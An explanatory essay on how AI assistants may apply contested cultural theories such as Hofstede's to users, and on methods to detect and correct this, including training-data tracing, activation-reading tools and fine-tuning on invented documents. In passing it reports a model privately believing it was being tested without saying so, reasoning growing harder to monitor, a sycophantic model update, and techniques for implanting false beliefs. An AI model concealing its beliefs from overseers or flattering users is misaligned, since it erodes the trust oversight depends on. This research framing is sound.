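A theory's influence is harder to detect than a hint's. The researcher knows what the hint was and where it appeared, and can compare the answers with and without it. A theory absorbed in training isn't in the prompt. If the reasoning includes the claim "Singaporeans are comfortable with ambiguity", the researcher has a good lead and can test whether the advice changes with the country. But the theory could have influenced the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention Singapore.

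Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey's December 2026 post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A capable model would have little need to write down an assumption about what Singaporeans want, because making one doesn't require a long calculation.

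### Tracing a reply to the training text

Another approach is to look for the documents a model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool finds passages in a reply that also appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most distinctive, and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 3.2 billion documents and typically finishes in under five seconds.

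If OLMo wrote a distinctive sentence about Singapore that also appears in a management textbook, the tool could find the textbook. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against concluding that the documents it finds caused the reply. The same sentence might appear in a textbook, a travel guide and a student essay, and the model might have written it even if none of them had been in the training data.

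The tool also misses paraphrases, which is how theories usually appear in advice. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a similar weakness with computer code. When the researchers renamed a program's variables, each new name broke up a matching passage, leaving only short fragments that many documents shared. The tool then did much worse than its competitor on passages of more than 15 tokens (words or parts of words). In prose, changing "tolerates ambiguity" to "doesn't mind uncertainty" would break a match in the same way.

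Influence functions come closer to identifying what caused an answer. They use the mathematics of training to estimate how much each training example affected the answer, even when the two are worded differently. Liu, Blanton and colleagues judged that, as of 2025, they required too much computation for training data with trillions of tokens.

Researchers have tested ways to trace an answer that need less compute, but on simpler problems. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which researchers train a model further on a set of abstracts, identify the facts it gets right only after this training, and check whether the tracing method can find the abstracts that state those facts. A model's belief about Singapore probably doesn't come from one abstract. If it comes from thousands of documents that each had a tiny effect, even a perfect tracing method would return a very long list.

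It might be more useful to add up the estimated influence of each kind of document, such as textbooks, travel guides and survey reports. The index behind OLMoTrace can also count how often a phrase appears in the training data. If "Singapore" rarely appeared near "uncertainty avoidance", Hofstede would be an unlikely source for OLMo's advice. A high count would show only that the model could have learned the theory.

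### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for an assumption inside the model, where it may be active even if the reply doesn't mention it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into an English description. The second reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the state.

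The descriptions included traits the model could infer about the user, such as gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a description just before the career advice mentioned a culture comfortable with ambiguity, that would be much closer to direct evidence of borrowed reasoning than anything in the reply.

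The descriptions may still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require them to be true. The copy that writes them has also learned about Hofstede, so if the original model's state contained only "Singapore" and "risk", the copy might add his theory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing the prompt.

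A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Single concepts may be too coarse to show whether reasoning comes from a theory. If the lens found "rules" while a model was discussing Singapore, the model could be drawing on either GLOBE or the country's popular image. Researchers could look for the theory's own categories instead, but probes built from those categories are circular, like the ones for moral foundations.

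To show that an assumption affects a model's advice, researchers have to change the assumption and see whether the advice changes. Suppose a model gives Singaporeans different advice from everyone else. If the difference disappears when researchers suppress the model's association between Singapore and comfort with uncertainty, that association is a likely cause. They would still need the discriminating cases to work out where the association came from.

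Lindsey also writes that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In research on borrowed theories, they are probably most useful for suggesting assumptions to test.

### Teaching a model an invented theory

The strongest causal test would control whether the model had learned the theory. Removing Hofstede's theory from a model's training text and retraining it would be extremely expensive, and traces would remain in thousands of documents that don't name him. It is much easier to train a model on a theory that nobody has heard of.

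Researchers can test for borrowed reasoning with synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on invented documents that treat some claim as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes the procedure, based on earlier work by Rowan Wang and colleagues. A language model writes 10,000 documents for each false fact, including news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary that take the fact for granted. The researchers then train the model being studied on these documents once. They also tried a cheaper version, in which a model learns to treat facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than putting the fact in an ordinary prompt, but the model stopped defending the fact when users objected over several turns. A test of how well an assumption survives a user's objections should therefore use the full procedure.

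Researchers might invent a theory of values, such as a fictional psychologist's "terrain theory" that people from mountain regions like to settle decisions quickly, while people from lowlands like to keep their options open. They would train several copies of one model on different sets of documents, adding unrelated documents where needed so that every copy gets the same amount of text. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) used a similar mixture of synthetic documents and ordinary web text to instil a behavioural profile, and tested the model's general abilities before and after.

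Then a user who mentions growing up in a mountain village asks whether to accept a job offer now or wait for another. In a matching version, the user grew up on a river delta. Neither mentions the theory. These invented results show what the researchers would compare:

| Documents used in training | Mountain user told to accept now | Lowland user told to accept now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
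| None about the theory | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| Theory | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| Theory and published criticism | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
| Same claim in travel writing, no theory | 61% | 50% | 11 points |

The theory's effect on advice is the difference in the second row minus the difference in the first:

effect = (69 − 50) − (52 − 51) = 18 points

In the third row, the criticism reduces the effect only to 16 points. The researchers would also ask that copy directly whether terrain theory is sound. If it listed the objections but still gave different advice to people from mountains and lowlands, this would show that a model can state the criticisms of a theory and still apply it. If the difference instead fell to about 1 point, criticism in the training text would be enough to counter the theory's effect, at least for this theory. The last row would show how much of the effect depends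 on having a theory at all.

The test could also help explain why criticism fails, if it does. Researchers could train one copy of the model on a single objection repeated in thousands of documents, and another on many different objections totaling the same amount of text. A weaker effect on the second copy would support the idea that a theory has an advantage because it is one consistent claim, while its critics make many separate ones.

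There is already some evidence that consistency matters. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments that varied the invented documents. Agreement between documents and direct repetition of the false fact strengthened the model's belief in it most. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents mattered much less, although replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief somewhat.

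Adding criticism of a theory to a model's training documents makes them less consistent, so the model might apply the theory less without having learned anything about its flaws. To check, researchers could train another copy of the model on documents that contradict the theory without giving reasons. If these reduced the model's use of the theory at least as much as sound objections did, the quality of the criticism would seem to make little difference.

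Unlike Hofstede's theory, an invented theory also has no popular stereotype behind it, unless the researchers create one. The model learns it from a burst of documents at the end of training, whereas real models learned about Hofstede before post-training. Researchers with access to a model at an earlier stage could add terrain theory before post-training and run the same test on the finished assistant.

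## Ways to correct it, and what they cost

If an experiment like the one with terrain theory showed that published criticism weakens a theory's effect on advice, the obvious remedy would be to add more criticism to real training text. Developers could gather the objections to Hofstede, spell out what they imply for everyday questions, date each claim and add recent survey results. Where a page gives Japan an individualism score of 46, they could add that the score comes from IBM staff around 1970, and that later comparisons with the United States mostly found no clear difference. Labels should help, since models in Gracia's test could reliably tell an error from its official correction only when each passage had a date and a label.

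### Teaching a model the objections

A model might learn the objections without using them. *Believe It or Not* describes a way to check for this with invented facts. The researchers gave 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each fact, the researchers then set tasks where it mattered but nobody mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

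Stating the fact in a persuasive prompt was enough for the model to use it in such tasks, but the model often gave it up when challenged. Directly editing the parts of the model associated with a fact worked badly throughout. Training on 40,000 invented documents worked best. After this training, the model applied most of the facts even several logical steps from the original claim, and usually defended them when challenged.

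This is encouraging because it shows that added documents can change what a model does as well as what it recites. Training also instilled plausible facts more firmly than absurd ones, and the objections to Hofstede are plausible. But "researchers disagree about Japan, and people there differ a lot" is probably harder to teach than an oven temperature, since a model can learn it without changing any particular piece of advice. Some of the trained models were inconsistent. One that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. A model could likewise criticise Hofstede in an essay and rely on him when advising someone.

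The method also tended to make the model bring up the fact in reply to unrelated questions. A model taught about IBM's sampling, for example, might mention it when asked for a restaurant in Osaka. The researchers therefore had to mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages and mark the invented documents with a tag. The training also works for false claims, so a developer who picked the wrong side of a dispute could make a model defend it.

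Deleting everything about a theory would leave the model unable to help a student with an essay on Hofstede, and the model could still learn the stereotype from travel guides. Evidence from a different problem also favours correction. Training a model on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that rewriting some of the harmful examples reduced this effect more than removing the same examples did. It also reports that, in a model already damaged this way, corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the questions that had caused the damage. If theories behave similarly, developers may not need a separate correction for every country. However, the dispute about Japan lacks the agreed correction that bad medical advice usually has.

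### What developers tell their models about assumptions

Developers can also use post-training to reward replies that don't presume too much. Two leading companies publish documents about the behaviour they want. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* acknowledges that an assistant "rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values, or context". It tells the assistant to weigh how much a wrong assumption would matter against the inconvenience of a question. It says the assistant should usually attempt an answer, state its assumptions and let the user correct them.

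In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to know what to ask their nurse before a procedure. A reply that refers to the nurse as "her" breaks the rule, because the user hasn't mentioned the nurse's gender. Likewise, the Osaka user hasn't mentioned duty, so the same rule should cover the reply about harmony. It would be harder to enforce there than with "her", because a rater may mistake an unfounded remark about harmony for cultural sensitivity. The rule is also only a guideline, which context can implicitly override, and a model might treat the word "Osaka" as that context.

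According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to the manager who asks how to give feedback to a Japanese team "since they're collectivist". It is less clearly relevant to the Osaka user, who stated no premise for the assistant to question.

Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. It wants Claude to "treat users like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them", which is a good argument against telling someone what they owe the group. Claude uses the company's constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants, to write example conversations and rank possible replies for training later models. This makes it easy to spread a principle through a lot of training data, but it could also spread an assumption, for example if Claude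 writes conversations in which a Japanese user worries about harmony.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model sycophantic, although OpenAI's document prohibits sycophancy. The documents are therefore good evidence of what the companies want but weak evidence of how an assistant will treat the Osaka user.

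### How post-training can make a model less flexible

Post-training can make it harder for a model to set an assumption aside. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of everyday choices, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The choices came from a benchmark built on Hofstede's six dimensions, with one answer for each end of a dimension. The experiment uses the dimensions only as a source of opposing answers, so it doesn't depend on Hofstede being right about countries.

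When trained on example answers, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which were left out of the training. With more training, they also got worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, which Dierking and colleagues call a loss of steerability. For a user, this would mean saying "I want to put my family first" and still getting advice about personal freedom.

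A small preference among raters can have a large effect. One standard method trains a model to earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from where it started. If replies expressing one view always earn Δ more reward than replies expressing the other, the ideal result is

odds after training = odds before training × exp(β × Δ)

where β is how strongly the training pushes. Suppose the two views start out equally common and the gap in reward is only 0.1. With β at 10, the favoured view appears in 73% of replies, and with β at 50 it appears in 99.3%. Raters who slightly prefer advice about following one's dreams could end up with an assistant that hardly ever recommends anything else.

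The trained models had mostly stopped recognising which answer fitted the opposing view. Much less often, they recognised it but chose the other answer. Dierking and colleagues then trained Llama only to identify which answer expressed which view. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the model largely kept its trained default. Some of the recovery may be due to similar wording, since the recognition questions closely resembled the steering instructions.

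Rewarding more individualist advice for Japanese users might remove the assumption about harmony from the Osaka reply, but it could also make the assistant worse at helping Japanese users who do put their families first. Real post-training combines many aims, so this loss may be milder than in these deliberately one-sided experiments. It would probably still be safer to train on pairs of users from the same country who want opposite things, and reward replies that reflect the difference.

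Another option is to set how often each view should appear. Under the method that Dierking and colleagues propose, the ideal share of replies expressing a view is

new share ∝ (share without a target)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If ordinary training would produce a 95–5 split, the target is 50–50 and α is 0.5, the result is about 81–19. In a preliminary test, the method moved a model's mix of views on one dimension closer to the target while training pushed it towards one end of another.

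A good mix of answers across all users doesn't help any one of them much. Half the people who want to leave the family firm could still get a lecture about duty. Somebody also has to choose the target mix, and a developer who based it on Hofstede's country scores would reintroduce the theory into the model.

### A better answer for the Osaka user

An assistant can avoid much of this trouble by finding out what the user wants. Instead of bringing up harmony and duty to the group, it could reply:

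> Because it's your family's firm, leaving could affect more than your job. What attracts you to the other position, and is anyone counting on you to take over? I'd compare the pay, hours and security of each job, and find out whether you could come back if the new one doesn't work out.

This reply still mentions the family, but because the user brought up a family firm. It would make just as much sense to someone in Ohio. It also gives the user something to do before they answer, in line with OpenAI's advice to start helping while asking.

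The assistant learns from the user's answer what the main issue is. If the user says they have wanted to design bridges since school and a cousin is keen to run the firm, the assistant can help with the job offer. If the user says their parents would have to close the firm, the assistant should discuss that, and duty may be the main issue after all.

The user might also ask what people in Japan usually think about leaving a family business. Group information is then exactly what they want, and the assistant should say where it comes from:

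> I don't have a survey on that exact question. Hofstede's studies from around 1970 rated Japan as more collectivist than the United States, but most later comparisons haven't found a clear difference, and people in Japan vary a lot. I wouldn't use any of this to guess what your parents think.

Naming the theory lets the user look it up or reject it. It might also make a weak claim sound authoritative, so the caveat needs to appear next to the name.

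Developers could ask for such replies in the instructions they give an assistant before a conversation starts. Prompts that described the specific error helped in the experiments on neuromyths and party stereotypes, so an instruction such as "don't infer what a user wants from their country" seems more promising than a general request to be unbiased. Those experiments dealt with other errors, though, so the instruction still needs to be tested on this one.

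### How much a person's own words help

There is good evidence that people's own accounts of their lives are more informative than demographic facts. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 American adults fill in surveys and talk to an AI interviewer for about two hours each. In the paper's November 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

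| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

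Using demographic facts such as age, race and party was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. When the model had both the interview and survey answers, it matched participants' answers 92% as accurately as the participants matched their own when asked again, compared with 76% when it had demographics.

Adding people's interview and survey answers also made the predictions less stereotyped. With only demographics, the model greatly overstated how closely people's attitudes matched their political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.57 when the real one was 0.26. With the added answers, the correlation fell to 0.38. Park told Stanford HAI that interviews contain people's idiosyncrasies, so models "don't resort to making race-based generalizations as often".

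The short paragraphs were no more useful than demographics, and predictions based on them were closer to what the model would expect from the person's demographics than to the person's own answers. A user who writes three general sentences about themselves may therefore do little to keep an assistant from stereotyping them. Relevance probably matters more than length. The interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten.

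*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) warns that when an interview contains the answer to a question, the model is looking the answer up rather than predicting it. Park and colleagues had removed questions that substantially overlapped with the interview, but people's stories still contained some of the answers. This matters for researchers measuring how well models predict, but an assistant should use what the user has already told it.

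All the study's participants lived in the United States, so it can't show how much a person's country adds. The interviews also didn't improve predictions of how people played economic games for real money. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and in both cases the model predicted more rational behavior than people showed. A person's own words seem to predict what they will say better than what they will do. The Osaka user's account of why they want to leave may be accurate and still not predict whether they will resign.

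### Do home-made lists of values escape theory?

Another remedy is to draw up a list of values from what people or models say, instead of sorting values into a theorist's categories. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic used a model to extract the values Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, and found more than 3,000. Such a list can distinguish values that Schwartz's ten categories would group together. But these were mostly values that an assistant expressed while doing its job, so they describe its users only indirectly.

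In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for structure in such a list. They used language models to extract values from text that other models had written, and kept only the more frequent of any near-duplicates. They then measured the remaining values in 33 models, each under 21 prompts that steered it towards different values, and used a method related to factor analysis to find which values went together. They found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

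This replaces Schwartz's theory with another, the psycho-lexical hypothesis, which holds that every important value is reflected in language. That is a reasonable guess, but values that people act on without talking about them would be missing. The models that extracted and scored the values have also learned from psychology texts, and the steering prompts may have created some of the groupings. As with Hofstede's work goals, someone had to look at each cluster and choose a name for it.

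Ye and colleagues report that their five factors described models better than Schwartz's values did on three tests. They designed the tests themselves, and factors derived from models' text have an advantage at describing models. The results don't show whether users think in terms of "self-competence."

Researchers can also ask people directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model interview 500 Americans about what should guide an assistant's reply to difficult questions, including one about abortion. The participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and their judgments formed a network called a moral graph. The method keeps the context that a questionnaire leaves out. But it also rests on a theory, drawn from philosophers such as Charles Taylor, and it assumes that people can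 recognise one value as wiser than another, where some people would say the two are just different.

PRISM, a 2024 dataset, relies on fewer assumptions. It links the stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of models' replies in live conversations. Researchers can therefore compare two people from the same country without first scoring either of them on individualism. But a rating shows only that someone preferred one reply to another. Researchers still have to interpret that preference to infer a value, perhaps with the help of a theory.

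None of these methods is free of theory, but they make it easier to notice when a theory's categories don't fit. Researchers need some categories to compare thousands of people, but an assistant talking to one person usually doesn't. It can work with "wants to design bridges" without deciding whether that counts as self-direction or achievement.

### When asking is worth the trouble

An assistant that asked about every uncertainty would be exhausting. A simple rule is to ask when

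p × L > c

where p is the chance that the assistant's assumption is wrong, L is the cost to the user if it is, and c is the cost of answering the question. Suppose that a question takes the user half a minute and that wrong advice would waste ten minutes. Asking is worthwhile if p is above 5%. For a decision about someone's career, the loss could be much larger than ten minutes, so even a small chance of error would justify the question.

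The rule depends on the assistant having a realistic estimate of p. Using the theory's figures from the earlier worked example, an assistant would estimate only a 2% chance that the Osaka user leaned towards their own wishes over the family's, and wouldn't ask, even though the chance is 69% with the group's true figures. An overconfident theory therefore misleads the assistant and also makes the question that would correct the mistake seem unnecessary.

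Ignoring groups altogether would also have a drawback. Given the American default that Arif and colleagues found, an assistant told to ignore nationality would probably give everyone American advice while appearing neutral. It would do better to use the country for facts about the user's surroundings, such as employment law or how local employers regard people who change jobs, and ask what the user wants. The line isn't always clear, because relatives' likely expectations are also facts about the surroundings, and an assistant could easily take them from the same contested theory.

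Adding criticism to every mention of a theory can also mislead. OpenAI tells its models to give each view attention in proportion to its ["level of acceptance and evidential support"]. These two criteria conflict for Hofstede's theory, which is very popular even though the scales in its current questionnaire have very poor reliability. It would be false balance to call the reliability of those scales "debated", but it would also be unfair to call Japanese collectivism a myth, because serious researchers still defend it. In most advice, the assistant can leave out the dispute by not relying on the theory.

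The hardest drawback to avoid is the loss of privacy. To learn what someone wants from their family, an assistant needs information about the family, and possibly about money, health or religion. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview, surveys and experiments, but an assistant that stores past conversations could collect similar material without the user agreeing to an interview. A profile that predicts someone's answers would also be useful to anyone trying to persuade them. Park has called for social standards and protections against misuse.

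Assistants may need far less than that. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. For a single decision, two or three relevant answers may be enough. An assistant could also discard the answers afterwards, but then it would start the next conversation with its default assumptions about someone from Osaka.
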